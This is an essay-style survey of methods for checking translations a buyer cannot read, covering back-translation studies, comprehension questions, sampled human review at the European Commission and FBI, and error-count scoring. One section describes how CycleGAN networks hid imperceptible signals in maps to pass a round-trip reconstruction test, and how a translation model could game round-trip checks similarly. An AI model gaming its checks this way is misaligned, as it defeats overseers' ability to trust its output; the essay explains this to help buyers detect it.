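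The method still depends on the back-translation. Ki and colleagues assume that back-translation by a good system is unlikely to mask errors and will at worst add new ones, which would make the check too cautious. The German *depressiv*, which came back as a harmless "depressed", is a counterexample from human translation. Questions would not have helped there, because the answers would be the same if the English was the same.

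The first test of the system used planted errors. GPT-4o altered human translations of COVID-19 texts in five languages, sometimes trivially and sometimes by changing the meaning. The average word-overlap score was 0.815 for translations with a spelling mistake and 0.496 for those with an altered meaning. The gap was much smaller for real machine errors in biomedical texts. Sentences whose worst error was negligible averaged 0.736, and sentences with a critical error averaged 0.688. With so small a difference, the score is unlikely to distinguish a single bad sentence from a good one.

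Ki and colleagues also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each biomedical sentence based on the score. These decisions agreed with professional translators' judgments 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the best competing method. A cruder rule, which rejected a sentence only if more than five answers differed, agreed 74.19% of the time. The sentences had 3.4 questions each on average, so this rule must have accepted nearly all of them. Most of the sentences were evidently acceptable, and using the question score was barely better than accepting them all.

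### Confident senders

Studies with simulated users also leave out the person who has to read the translation. For *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues recruited 52 English speakers and showed them screenshots of web forms, such as a hotel's box for special requests. Participants typed the message in English, and a tool translated it into Czech or Estonian. Depending on the screenshot, the tool also showed a back-translation, red highlights on doubtful words, suggested paraphrases, a mixture of these, or nothing. Participants could reword their English as often as they liked before submitting the translation and rating their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian then rated its quality.

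Across 2,486 scenes, back-translation raised participants' confidence by about 0.6 points but made no significant difference to translation quality. Confidence correlated only weakly with quality overall (0.14). Participants were about as confident in a fast Czech system as in a slower one that produced better translations, and Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the speed may have reassured them.

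Some of the extra confidence may have been deserved, although the result looks like false reassurance. The translations were mostly good, with an average quality of 4.19 out of 5, which left little room for improvement, while average confidence was only 3.59. The experiment also scored only the quality of what participants submitted, so using the back-translation to confirm that a translation was good would not have raised the score.

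The rewording is more worrying because it may change the message. Zouhar and colleagues compared final versions with earlier complete attempts in the scenes where participants had made any. When participants had only a back-translation to help them, the final translation matched their typed English better than the earlier ones had, by 0.33 points. But their English matched the message on the form less well, by 0.24 points, so the translation ended up only slightly closer to that message, and the difference was not significant. Some of the 0.24-point drop may have come from raters who treated any rewording as a change of meaning.

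Rewording the source text could correct a translation or introduce an error. One participant's "I teach my son English" produced a Czech sentence about teaching him an Englishman, and changing "English" to "English language" fixed it. Another replaced "my ID has expired" with "my ID is out of date", and the Czech then meant that the card had become obsolete. A doctor who rewrites an instruction until its back-translation looks right should compare that back-translation with her first draft, since her latest draft may no longer mean what she intended.

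### Physicians and the antibiotic instruction

In Mehandru and colleagues' experiment, 65 physicians decided whether to give a patient each of 28 Chinese sentences, which Google Translate had produced from real discharge instructions. They could not reword anything. Three bilingual physicians had found 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. The participants first judged all 28 without help. Then 35 judged them again with Google's back-translation, and the other 30 with quality estimation, in which a model predicts how good a translation is. The model rated the meaning as consistent with the source, mostly retained, or only partly preserved.

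Mehandru and colleagues weighted the decisions by confidence, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. Quality estimation raised one group's average score from 11.2 to 19.6. The other group used back-translation, and its average went from 7.9 to 8.6, which is no real change. The groups already differed by about three points before anyone had help, so the feedback does not explain all of the final gap.

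When translations were dangerous, by contrast, physicians did better with back-translation than with quality estimation. One sentence told the patient to take two antibiotics, doxycycline twice a day and Keflex four times a day, and the bilingual physicians rated its translation as high-risk. With back-translation, 94% of physicians rightly refused to give the translation to the patient, against 53% with quality estimation. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", the figures were 91% and 37%. A sentence telling patients to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin was judged correctly by only 31% of physicians using back-translation, but the risk there was mild and quality estimation did worse still.

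Part of the difference comes from the ratings. Nine translations posed a moderate risk or worse, and the model rated two of them as consistent with the source and five as retaining most of its meaning. A translation can retain most of the meaning and still leave out the dose. A physician who trusted the ratings would probably have passed on seven of the nine.

### Better judgment or more refusals

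A physician who refused every sentence would have caught all 13 bad translations, including the one about antibiotics, but would have wrongly refused the 15 good ones. So 94% on a bad sentence means little unless we know how often the same physicians refused good ones. Mehandru and colleagues found that the back-translation group did better on inadequate translations and the quality-estimation group did better on adequate ones. Since back-translation did not change the overall score, much of its success on dangerous sentences may have come from physicians becoming more willing to refuse.

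That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same physicians were right 97% of the time about a garbled epilepsy instruction but only 31% of the time about the painkillers. They were clearly reacting to the English they read. But clumsy English could also make them distrust a sound translation. One sentence explained that the patient had been in hospital after passing out when an IV was put in. It came back as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection". Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so the software has to choose a tense when translating back into English, and a careful doctor may mistake a wrong tense for an error in the Chinese.

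Rejecting translations more readily makes sense if a missed error could kill someone, but less so when most sentences are fine. Nearly half the translations in the experiment were bad because the researchers chose error-prone sentences, whereas Khoong and colleagues found 19% of Chinese sentences inaccurate in ordinary instructions. On a real ward, the same readiness to reject would block many more good sentences for each bad one, and some of those patients would go home with instructions in English.

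A later experiment allows a direct check. For *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Each saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it first. Half were safe, according to bilingual annotators. Participants decided once without help and again with one of four kinds of feedback:

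- the questions and paired answers from AskQE, laid out in a table (76.5% of decisions correct)
- a back-translation (71.6%)
- a short assessment of the translation by an AI model (69.3%)
- the Spanish text with suspected errors highlighted (64.7%)

Every aid except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The question table scored highest, but its lead over back-translation was not significant, and the people who received it were already more accurate without help (65.9% correct, against 60.3% for the back-translation group). Back-translation raised accuracy by slightly more percentage points.

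Ki and colleagues also counted how often people changed their minds about good and bad translations. From those counts one can work out whether each kind of help improved judgment or just produced more refusals:

| Help | Bad translations refused, before and after | Good translations refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Question table | 54%, then 69% | 22%, then 15% |
| Back-translation | 51%, then 62% | 31%, then 19% |
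| AI explanation | 53%, then 68% | 27%, then 31% |
| Error highlights | 47%, then 54% | 27%, then 25% |

Back-translation and the question table improved both columns, so people became better at telling good translations from bad. With the AI explanations, people caught about as many bad translations as with the question table, but they also refused more good ones. Participants still rated all three methods equally helpful. The highlights did little, as one might expect, since they marked words the reader does not understand. One participant complained of not being told what the highlighted words meant.

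Even with the question table, people passed 31% of the bad translations. At the same rates, people checking 100 sentences, 8 of them bad, would catch five or six of the bad ones, miss the other two or three, and hold back about 14 good ones.

People may not improve much with practice either. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 people read machine translations of spoken French and chose which sentences to send to a professional. Each request lost them points, and missing an error that mattered lost them more. People with good or moderate French learned to pick out the faulty sentence. The 13 with only basic French tended to send more and more sentences to avoid the penalty, again showing a readiness to refuse translations. Highlighting errors in the English text, which participants could read, improved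 their decisions but also encouraged them to rely too much on the highlights.

### Why the experiments disagree

Back-translation helped people judge translations better in Ki and colleagues' experiment but did not help the physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' study overall. The likeliest reason is that the two studies used different kinds of errors. Most of Ki and colleagues' Spanish sentences were human translations into which GPT-4o had inserted a single error, and nine of the ten bad ones contained a critical error such as a changed or missing phrase. Translating a sentence like that back produces clean English with one fact wrong. Mehandru and colleagues' Chinese sentences contained real machine translation errors, which can be spread across a sentence and mix with new errors from the back-translation.

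Planted errors are also less likely to cancel out in back-translation. GPT-4o made the errors and Google Translate translated the text back, so there was no particular reason for the two to share a mistake, whereas the physicians' Chinese went through Google Translate in both directions. Ki and colleagues also removed borderline cases by keeping only examples on which their bilingual annotators largely agreed. Their participants' results are therefore probably better than a ward could expect with real errors, even in Spanish.

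The usefulness of back-translation also depends on the language. Spanish and English build sentences in similar ways, so a good Spanish translation often returns to English almost word for word, and any difference is easy to notice. A good Chinese translation can sound odd when translated back. This would explain why back-translation reduced needless refusals in Spanish but seemed to increase them in Chinese, although nobody has run the same experiment in both languages.

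The studies also reached different results on confidence. Zouhar and colleagues' participants trusted their translations more after seeing the back-translations. Mehandru and colleagues' physicians rated their confidence in using Google's back-translation at work at only 1.6 out of 5. But the first group mostly saw good translations of everyday messages for web forms, and could rewrite anything that looked wrong. The physicians were judging a set in which nearly half the translations were wrong and about a third were dangerous, and they could only refuse a bad one. People seem to base their confidence on how the back-translated English reads, which makes sense but can mislead them when a bad translation produces a good back-translation.

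### Asking a reader of the translation

Comprehension questions can also be put to someone who reads the target language, so no back-translation is needed. In *OUVIA*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026) tested this with spoken messages. An English speaker recorded a message of 40 to 60 words, such as a request to a pharmacist, and one of four systems translated it into Portuguese. A native Portuguese speaker read the translation and answered up to ten questions about it. A bilingual person marked the answers and scored the translation out of 100.

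Senders rated how satisfied they were with the translation, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it. They gave ratings first with only the Portuguese text, which they could not read, and again after seeing the reader's results and the bilingual person's score. The study collected 1,738 judgments from 174 senders. On a five-point scale, average ratings fell from 4.06 to 3.87 among white Americans, from 3.68 to 3.48 among Black Americans, and from 3.76 to 3.35 among Hindi speakers using English as a second language. The larger fall among Hindi speakers was reasonable because their translations were worse.

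The average drop of a fifth of a point understates the effect. Ratings also spread out in all three groups, because senders had begun to rate some translations differently from others instead of marking them all down equally. They could hardly have done this from the Portuguese alone, which they could not read. However, they saw the answers and the bilingual score together, so the experiment cannot show which of the two changed their ratings.

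The share of questions that the reader answered correctly predicted senders' final ratings better than the bilingual person's overall score did (correlations of 0.63 and 0.56). The best automatic score had a correlation of 0.49, but that comparison is unfair because senders had not seen the automatic scores. The ratings reflect whether senders would rely on a translation, and senders can misjudge whether they should.

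A hospital would still need a bilingual person to mark the answers, which are written in another language, and that person could read the translation instead. Marking is easier, though. Attanasio and colleagues used ordinary bilingual people rather than professional translators, reasoning that the task requires only comprehension. An interpreter already on the phone with the patient could mark the answers in a few minutes.

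The wording of a question can hide a translation error. A patient asked "For how many days should you stop the kidney medicine?" learns from the question to stop taking it, even if the translation said otherwise. "What will you do about your kidney medicine tonight?" avoids this problem. Attanasio and colleagues had an AI model write the questions in English and then translate them into Portuguese, which adds another translation that the sender cannot read. Questions based on the original also miss anything added in translation, such as a sentence allowing the patient to drink alcohol.

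### A system that learns to pass the round trip

Nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the check. A vendor who knows that a ward uses Google Translate can run the same test before delivery, repeatedly and for free. A lazy vendor could adjust the Chinese until the English back-translation reads well, which might leave patients with stilted Chinese. A dishonest vendor could keep rewording a deliberate mistranslation until the back-translation no longer revealed it. Vendors can't run unlimited free trials with a human back-translator. Automatic comprehension questions can be gamed in the same way as machine back-translation if the vendor can generate them too.

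Software can search far more thoroughly than a vendor can, and it does not need a dishonest motive. The clearest demonstration comes from images. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a system that learns to turn aerial photographs into maps and maps into photographs. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) One network, F, draws a map from a photograph *x*, and another, G, draws a photograph from the map. Training rewards them for maps that look like real maps. It also penalises any difference between the original photograph and the one that comes back, measured as

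‖G(F(*x*)) − *x*‖

with a matching term for trips that start from a map. This is back-translation turned into a training target.

The trained system recovered photographs almost perfectly from its maps, although a map should leave out too much detail for that to be possible. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof was missing from the map, which showed plain grey there, but reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the map, they found a faint pattern across areas that had looked empty. F had encoded the missing details in variations too slight for a person to see, and G had learned to decode them.

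They confirmed this by altering the maps. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a viewer to notice, ruined the returned photograph, as did saving the map as an ordinary JPEG. They could also add a faint signal to almost any map and make G produce a photograph of their choice. As training went on, G responded to weaker and weaker signals, so the two networks were in effect working together to pass the test. An agency that supplies both the translation and the back-translation has a similar opportunity, but it would have to cheat on purpose, whereas the networks developed the trick because it lowered their error during training.

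Text has less room for invisible signals than an image, but a translator's choices of synonyms, word order and punctuation could carry information about the original English. None of the translation studies here found a system doing this. Developers use "back-translation" in training, but they usually mean translating ordinary text by machine to create extra training examples. Zouhar and colleagues' best Czech system learned from 65 million such sentences, and this kind of training doesn't reward a system for recovering its own input. The risk would arise if a developer trained a model to raise its round-trip score, especially if the same model translated in both directions. The model might not even need a hidden code, since very literal Chinese, or English words left untranslated, would also raise the score.

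*Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes a way to destroy the hidden signal in images before the return trip, using a filter that strips out fine detail between the two networks during training. The filtered system produced better artificial microscope images for training another program to find cell nuclei. The nearest equivalent for a discharge sheet would be to have an unrelated system rephrase the Chinese before a third one translates it back. That should scramble a code that depends on particular synonyms, but "keep taking the kidney medicine" would still come back with the same meaning. Rephrasing would also introduce mistakes, causing more false alarms. The ward would not need this step when a Chinese patient answers questions about the original sheet, because the patient cannot read a hidden code.

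## Independent review of a sample

With back-translation or comprehension questions, a doctor can judge a Chinese discharge sheet in English. She could instead ask a second bilingual person to compare the Chinese with the original and tell her whether it is right. The medical translator who counted more than 30 errors in the Portuguese health survey did this kind of review, after two back-translations had not revealed those errors.

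Reviewing a whole translation is expensive, so buyers often pay for a review of a sample and judge the rest by it. The doctor cannot judge the reviewer's work either, so the review is a credence good, just like the translation. A reviewer who never opened the file can send her the same "looks fine" as one who spent an hour on it.

### What the reviewer receives and returns

Responsive Translation, which sells such reviews, describes the process in *The Best Way to Check If a Translation Is Okay*. Reviewers receive the source text, the translation and any glossary or style guide the translator had to follow. They read the whole translation first, so that the source does not influence them, and note anything they do not understand. Then they read the source and compare the two texts a short section at a time, logging each error with its type and severity. The buyer gets the log and a summary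 of a paragraph or two, which says whether the translation is ready to use.

A careful agency also has an editor compare the translation with the source before delivery, a step called revision. ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, defines revision as assessing whether a translation suits its purpose, according to *Evaluation of outsourced translations* (Strandvik, 2017). The reviser works for the agency and corrects the errors she finds, so the buyer normally sees only the corrected text. An independent reviewer works for the buyer after delivery and reports the errors, which helps the buyer judge the agency and its revision as well as the translation.

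### When American hospitals must use a reviewer

In the United States, a hospital that machine-translates a discharge sheet has to have a person check it. The requirement comes from a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. Certified Languages International, an interpreting company, says the requirement was new in that rule. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a "qualified human translator" to review a machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A discharge sheet usually meets all three conditions.

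The rule took effect on 5 July 2024. That August, a federal court suspended only the parts concerning gender identity, according to slides from Lionbridge (2025), a translation company. The review requirement was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026.

*HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery of a letter from the health department, says that a hospital cannot treat employees as qualified translators merely because they describe themselves as proficient. It also says that critical documents must be reviewed "as soon as practicable", which may allow a ward to give a patient the translation first and have it checked later.

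As worded, the rule requires review of the whole machine translation, not just a sample. A hospital that uses a human translator must choose a qualified one, but nobody has to review the translation, even though Martos and colleagues found potentially harmful errors in 59% of the Chinese instructions that professionals had translated. The rule also doesn't require the reviewer of a machine translation to be independent, so the agency that ran the machine can supply the person who approves its output.

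### How many sentences to read

Suppose a share *p* of the sentences in a long translation is bad, and a reviewer reads *n* sentences chosen at random. Each has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one bad sentence is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Khoong and colleagues found that 2% of sentences machine-translated into Spanish and 8% of those machine-translated into Chinese were potentially harmful. This table uses those two rates, plus 0.1% to represent a much better translation.

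| Bad sentences in the text | Sentences read | Chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 36 | 95% |
| 2% | 50 | 64% |
| 2% | 150 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 150 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad sentence they read. If they notice only 60% of them, a rate of 2% looks like 1.2%. A reviewer who reads 50 sentences then has a 45% chance of finding an error, and has to read about 250 to reach 95%.

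A translation with errors can still produce a sample without any. If 6% of the sentences were bad, a reviewer who checked 50 at random would find no errors about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, *n* sentences without an error rule out only error rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The limit is about 6% after 50 clean sentences and 2% after 150. In a 1,000-sentence manual, a 2% error rate would mean 20 bad sentences.

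Measuring the error rate takes far more reading than finding one error. Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)*, worked out how much. They began with a very good translation that has about one error per 15-sentence page, or 0.07 per sentence. The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A reviewer must read 625 sentences, or about 42 pages, to narrow the error rate to between 0.05 and 0.09. Halving that margin takes four times the reading, or 2,500 sentences. Reading ten pages gives a range of 0.03 to 0.11, and reading one page gives a range of 0 to 0.19, which is too wide to be of much use to the buyer.

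Gladkoff and colleagues also give an example closer to ordinary practice, in which a reviewer reads 400 words of a 1,000-word job and finds two minor errors. Their formula puts the true rate between 0 and 0.173 errors per sentence. The upper end would mean about ten errors in the whole job. A rate of zero is impossible because the reviewer has already found two errors, so the formula is only a rough guide for samples this small. Gladkoff and colleagues also measured how much editing machine translations need. They found that samples of under 200 sentences gave unreliable averages for this measure, and they recommend reading more than 4,000 words.

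Buyers often have a reviewer check a fixed percentage of every document, such as a tenth. This makes little sense for measuring an error rate, because the estimate's precision depends on how many sentences the reviewer reads and hardly at all on the document's length, unless the sample is a large part of the document. A tenth of a 20-page report is two pages, too little for a useful estimate, while a tenth of a 500-page report is 50 pages, enough for a decent one.

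The chance of catching a single bad sentence, however, depends on the percentage of the text that the reviewer reads. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of a contract has a one-in-ten chance of reading the one clause that a translator altered, whether the contract has 100 sentences or 10,000.

Discharge sheets average only six or seven sentences, so a reviewer may as well read the whole sheet. A hospital can also judge its translation agency by reviewing a random sample of sheets. Twenty-five sheets from a month's work contain about 160 sentences, enough to form a rough opinion, but reviewing them does not help patients who have already gone home with unreviewed sheets.

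### Errors that come in clusters

All these calculations assume that errors are spread evenly over the text. Gladkoff and colleagues call this the best case and warn that clustered errors may require a much larger sample, or a full review. Their simulation agreed closely with their formula, but it also placed errors at random, so it cannot show how errors are distributed in real translations.

Errors in real translations are likely to cluster. An agency with a tight deadline may split a manual among five translators, one of whom is careless. A translator who is good at consent forms may not know the names of heart drugs, and will then make mistakes wherever the text mentions them.

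Suppose a 1,000-sentence manual has 20 bad sentences, all in one 100-sentence chapter. If the reviewer reads 50 consecutive sentences from a random starting point, the passage will overlap that chapter only about 16% of the time. If the bad sentences were spread evenly through the manual, the passage would include at least one about 64% of the time or more. Picking 50 separate sentences at random from the whole manual gives about a 64% chance of including a bad one, however the errors cluster. But reviewers need context to tell whom a pronoun refers to or whether a drug has the same name throughout. A sensible compromise is to take several short passages from each translator's share and each topic, which requires the buyer to know who translated what.

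Buyers cannot rely on an affordable random sample to catch rare critical errors. If one sentence in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 150 has a 14% chance of seeing a dangerous one. It is better to choose sentences by risk. Without knowing any Chinese, the doctor can mark the English sentences in which a mistake could hurt someone, such as those about which medicine to stop, how much to take and when to come back. The reviewer can then check all of these and sample the rest. The doctor cannot mark a sentence that exists only in the Chinese, so the reviewer should also read quickly through the whole translation for additions.

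The European Court of Justice goes further and revises the full translation of every ruling it sends out. According to Strandvik, the court does this because a ruling has legal effects, and its translators cannot guarantee that those effects are correct if they revise only parts of the translation.

### The European Commission's ten per cent

The European Commission sends out around a million pages a year for translation (European Commission, 2023). Unlike a typical buyer, it employs some 1,500 translators who can read the translations it receives. Its experience shows how well sampling works when a buyer already employs competent reviewers.

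In-house translators at the European Commission revise a 10% sample of each outsourced translation and give the whole job one of five marks, from "very good" to "unacceptable", according to Strandvik, a quality manager in its translation department. The mark moves the contractor up or down a ranking that determines who is offered work. Under the contract that ran from 2012 to 2016, contractors had to deliver texts that the Commission could use without changes, and a mark of "good" or "very good" was supposed to mean that they had. Almost 95% of translations got one of those two marks, yet the Commission's staff still checked two thirds of the outsourced pages, in addition to revising the samples.

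Either the second check was unnecessary or the marks were too generous, and Strandvik's account suggests that generous marking was a large part of the problem. Staff were credited with a tenth as much time for evaluating a page as for translating one, and four tenths as much for revising one, even though evaluating the sample meant revising it. Thorough evaluators therefore looked unproductive, and some evaluators read quickly and gave the contractor the benefit of the doubt. Others marked generously out of sympathy for freelancers, whose working conditions they assumed were worse than their own. Many departments also asked whether a translation had been useful in producing the final text. A translation that needed correcting throughout could still be useful in that sense, and was therefore marked "good".

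Some of the rechecking was justified whatever the mark, because a department that had sent out draft legislation or an article for publication did not dare to rely on a spot check. The 2016 guidelines state that the evaluation is mainly a step in clearing payment and that a 10% check does not guarantee the quality of the whole text. A poor mark now tends to trigger a wider check, and staff can decide to revise a speech or a binding law in full even after a good mark. A small group of validators also checks all the marks for consistency. They do not repeat the evaluations, so they can notice a mark that does not fit the listed errors, but not an error that the evaluator did not list.

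The marks have since become percentages. In the European Commission's *Your Guide to Working with DGT* (2025), a translation that needs no correction gets 100%, and one marked below 20% costs the contractor 80% of the fee. The contractor has five working days to object before the cut. The Commission also calculates a monthly pass rate for each contractor and language pair, but only when at least 500 pages were due and delivered. That threshold is sensible, because a month of pooled samples can be evidence of a contractor's quality in a way that two pages from one report cannot. But a large penalty gives contractors a strong reason to argue, and a busy evaluator may find it easier to mark a bad job at 25% than at 15%.

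### The FBI's linguists

FBI agents sometimes act on summaries of wiretapped calls in languages they do not know. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004), an audit by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, examined how the bureau checked the work of its roughly 1,200 linguists. The bureau's rules required a second linguist to review everything a new linguist translated in the first three months, and random pieces of work each quarter for the rest of the first year. After that, the rules required a review of every linguist once a year.

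None of the four offices that the auditors visited had reviewed all the work of its new linguists in those first three months. For linguists with more than a year's service, the auditors counted how many had ever had a review:

| Office | Linguists reviewed at least once | Unsatisfactory reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters translation center | 5 of 32 (16%) | 0 of 5 |
| San Francisco | 12 of 29 (41%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
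| New York | 71 of 105 (68%) | 5 of 71 (7%) |
| Washington, D.C. | 63 of 92 (68%) | 10 of 63 (16%) |

Across the four offices, 17 of 151 reviews (about one in nine) found unsatisfactory work, and 107 linguists had never been reviewed. None of the reviews at headquarters did, but there were only five, too few to be reassuring. An office where four in ten linguists did unsatisfactory work would still get a clean result from five reviews about 8% of the time.

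The reviews lapsed because the reviewers were the same overworked linguists who did the translating. The FBI was leaving nearly a quarter of its current intelligence wiretaps unmonitored, and taking a linguist off that work to check a colleague's would have left more calls unheard. The official in charge of quality control wanted a permanent staff of reviewers with no other duties.

The audit also pointed to work by FBI linguists that reviewers were not seeing. The linguists listen to calls and decide which ones matter. When a linguist marks a call "Not Pertinent", nobody writes a summary, so a reviewer who checks finished translations never comes across the call, even if the linguist missed or hid a coded phrase in it.

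The FBI changed its policy for reviewing translations at the end of 2004. According to *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the new reviews had to include randomly chosen material that the linguist had marked "Not Pertinent". Reviewers had to have special training, pass an exam and, whenever possible, work anonymously. The policy also set out what supervisors should do when someone disputed a result. But reviewers now had to check all of a new linguist's translations for only the first 40 hours of work, instead of three months.

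The bureau took longer to find out whether anyone was following the rules. In March 2005 headquarters was still not tracking the reviews and had not recorded the forms field offices sent in. The one employee helping to run the linguist programme did not know that tracking the results was her job. A national tracking system started the next month, but the records the FBI gave the auditors in July did not support the figures it had presented in May. Privacy SOS, a site run by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, reports that a later audit again found a problem with translation quality control.

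### Sibel Edmonds's allegations

Reviewers look for errors, but they cannot tell from an error alone whether the translator made it deliberately. The FBI faced a related difficulty in 2002, when Sibel Edmonds, a contract linguist, reported concerns about a co-worker that together amounted to an accusation of possible espionage. The FBI's security office decided the allegations were unfounded, and the bureau ended her contract that March.

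The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reached a different view in *A Review of the FBI's Actions in Connection With Allegations Raised* (2005). It found that documents or other witnesses supported many of Edmonds's core allegations about the co-worker, and that the FBI's inquiry had been "seriously deficient". It did not investigate whether the co-worker had committed espionage, but it noted that there might be innocent explanations and stated that the evidence did not prove espionage or any improper disclosure. Most of Edmonds's allegations on other subjects, such as travel expenses, lacked support. The details about the co-worker remain classified, and the Office does not say in the published summary that anyone distorted a translation.

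One allegation concerned the quality of the co-worker's work, which Edmonds took as a sign of a security problem. The Inspector General found that the evidence clearly supported the allegation. But the security officer saw only a performance issue and left the matter to others, while the language supervisor suggested that it might be a "training issue". Poor work usually is a training issue, but a bureau that treats every fault as one will never discover a deliberate fault. The Inspector General thought that the security officer should have gathered the facts himself.

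Those facts would have been hard to gather, because the FBI kept poor records of who had worked on what. When several linguists handled the same material, the computer system kept only the last one's name, and archiving deleted that name too. Staff destroyed the signed assignment sheets after entering the information in a database. The Inspector General recommended keeping the sheets, recording everyone who worked on each item, and having supervisors instead of linguists decide who reviews which material. Such records would help any buyer who suspects distortion. One reversed sentence in a reviewer's log does not prove distortion, but a buyer who knows who translated it can have someone read the rest of that translator's work and see whether the mistakes favour the same person.

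Colleagues who share a language are often the only people who can notice such a pattern, and Edmonds's experience would not encourage them to report one. The Inspector General concluded that her allegations were the most significant factor in the FBI's decision to dismiss her, and that the decision might deter others from coming forward. The FBI disagreed with that conclusion.

### Passing the review without doing the work

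The sampling formulas hold only if the vendor does not know which sentences the reviewer will read. An agency that picks the sample can send its best pages. If it knows that the buyer always checks the first five pages, it can give those to its best translator and run the rest through a free translation website. The buyer should wait for the finished translation and then draw the pages at random. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) states that the Parliament evaluates every delivered assignment on a randomly selected sample.

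Choosing the sample late and at random works well against carelessness, which affects many pages, but it is weak against a translator who alters one sentence. With a 10% sample, the altered sentence has a 90% chance of being left out, and even if the reviewer reads it, it looks like an honest mistake. A translator who alters one sentence in each of 20 documents has only a 12% chance that none of them will be sampled, but this helps the buyer only if somebody keeps the review logs and compares them.

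Reviewers can also be too close to the translator. According to Strandvik, Estonian has around a million speakers and Maltese about 450,000. In markets that small, the reviewer may well know the translator or hope for work from the same agency. At the FBI, the Inspector General found that linguists regularly gave their language supervisors small presents, against the bureau's rules. One supervisor had received key chains, worry beads, coffee mugs and a stone from the Berlin Wall. Nobody showed that the presents had influenced a review, but it is harder to fail the work of someone who gives you presents. Hiding the translator's name helps, though a reviewer in a team of three will probably guess it.

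An agency that sells both translation and review has an incentive to find fault with the current vendor's work, because doing so could win it the client. A buyer can reduce this incentive by paying the same fee whatever the verdict and telling the reviewer in advance that someone else will do any retranslation.

Even honest reviewers report matters of taste as errors. Strandvik says that most quality issues involve choices that are more or less appropriate rather than right or wrong, a distinction borrowed from the translation scholar Anthony Pym. A reviewer who would have phrased 30 sentences differently can return a log with 30 entries, and the doctor cannot tell it from a log of 30 real mistakes. For each entry, she can ask the reviewer to explain in English what the vendor's wording would lead a patient to wrongly believe or do. She has reason to withhold the sheet if the answer is "He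 would keep taking the kidney medicine," but not if it is "It sounds better this way." The vendor should have a chance to respond, and if the vendor and reviewer still disagree, another bilingual person can compare the two wordings without knowing whose they are.

### Checking the reviewer

The laziest reviewers approve the translation without reading it, and they rarely get caught because most sentences are fine and the buyer was hoping for approval. Neither the Inspector General's account of the FBI's new policy nor Strandvik's account of the Commission's guidelines describes a direct test for this, but a buyer can test for it in two ways.

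A buyer can give the same pages to two reviewers who do not know about each other. Suppose Li reports 8 errors and Chen reports 6, and 4 of them are the same. Chen found half of Li's errors, so he probably catches about half of all errors, which would put the total at about 12. Between them they found 10, which leaves about 2 that neither saw. This estimate is usually too low, because both reviewers tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error, which makes the overlap less reliable. But if one reports 8 serious errors and the other reports none, the buyer knows that something is wrong with at least one of the reviews.

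The other way is to plant errors and see whether the reviewer reports them. A doctor who knows no Chinese can do this by changing the English source, for example from "stop taking the kidney medicine" to "keep taking the kidney medicine", and leaving the Chinese alone. A reviewer who compares the two texts should report that they disagree. The test is safe as long as the reviewer only reports errors, which leaves the Chinese sheet unchanged, and the doctor keeps the altered English away from patients.

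A buyer can expose a reviewer who isn't reading the translation by planting a few errors in it. If there are three, a reviewer who does read it and catches 60% of errors would miss them all only about 6% of the time. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes that matter. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg is a poor choice because anyone can spot it by comparing digits with the original. The errors should also appear unpredictably across many jobs, or reviewers will learn which jobs to read carefully.

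Planted errors test a reviewer's attention and skill but not honesty. A reviewer who is colluding with a dishonest translator can report every planted error and stay silent about the sentence the translator altered. To guard against this, the buyer needs a second reviewer whom neither the translator nor the first reviewer knows about.

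## Scoring a translation by counting its errors

An independent reviewer might find 20 errors in the Chinese version of a hospital's patient handbook, but the doctor who ordered it cannot tell whether 20 is a lot. Linguistic quality assessment (LQA) gives her a way to judge. The reviewer records the type and severity of every error, a formula turns the record into a score, and the translation passes if the score reaches an agreed mark.

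Anyone can understand a score of 98 out of 100, and a buyer can compare it with the previous job's score. But the score depends on how the reviewer judges each error and on an earlier decision about how many points to deduct for each kind of error. A change in either can turn a pass into a fail.

### From LISA to ISO 5060

Translation companies began using lists of error types and severities in the 1990s. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* (Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2024) traces today's schemes back to the LISA QA Model, which had three severity levels and was named after the Localization Industry Standards Association. The car industry wrote its own scheme for service information, SAE International's *J2450_200112 Translation Quality Metric* (2001). SAE International considers both this version and the current one, *J2450_201608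 Translation Quality Metric* (2016), unsuitable for owner's manuals and marketing because they ignore errors of style.

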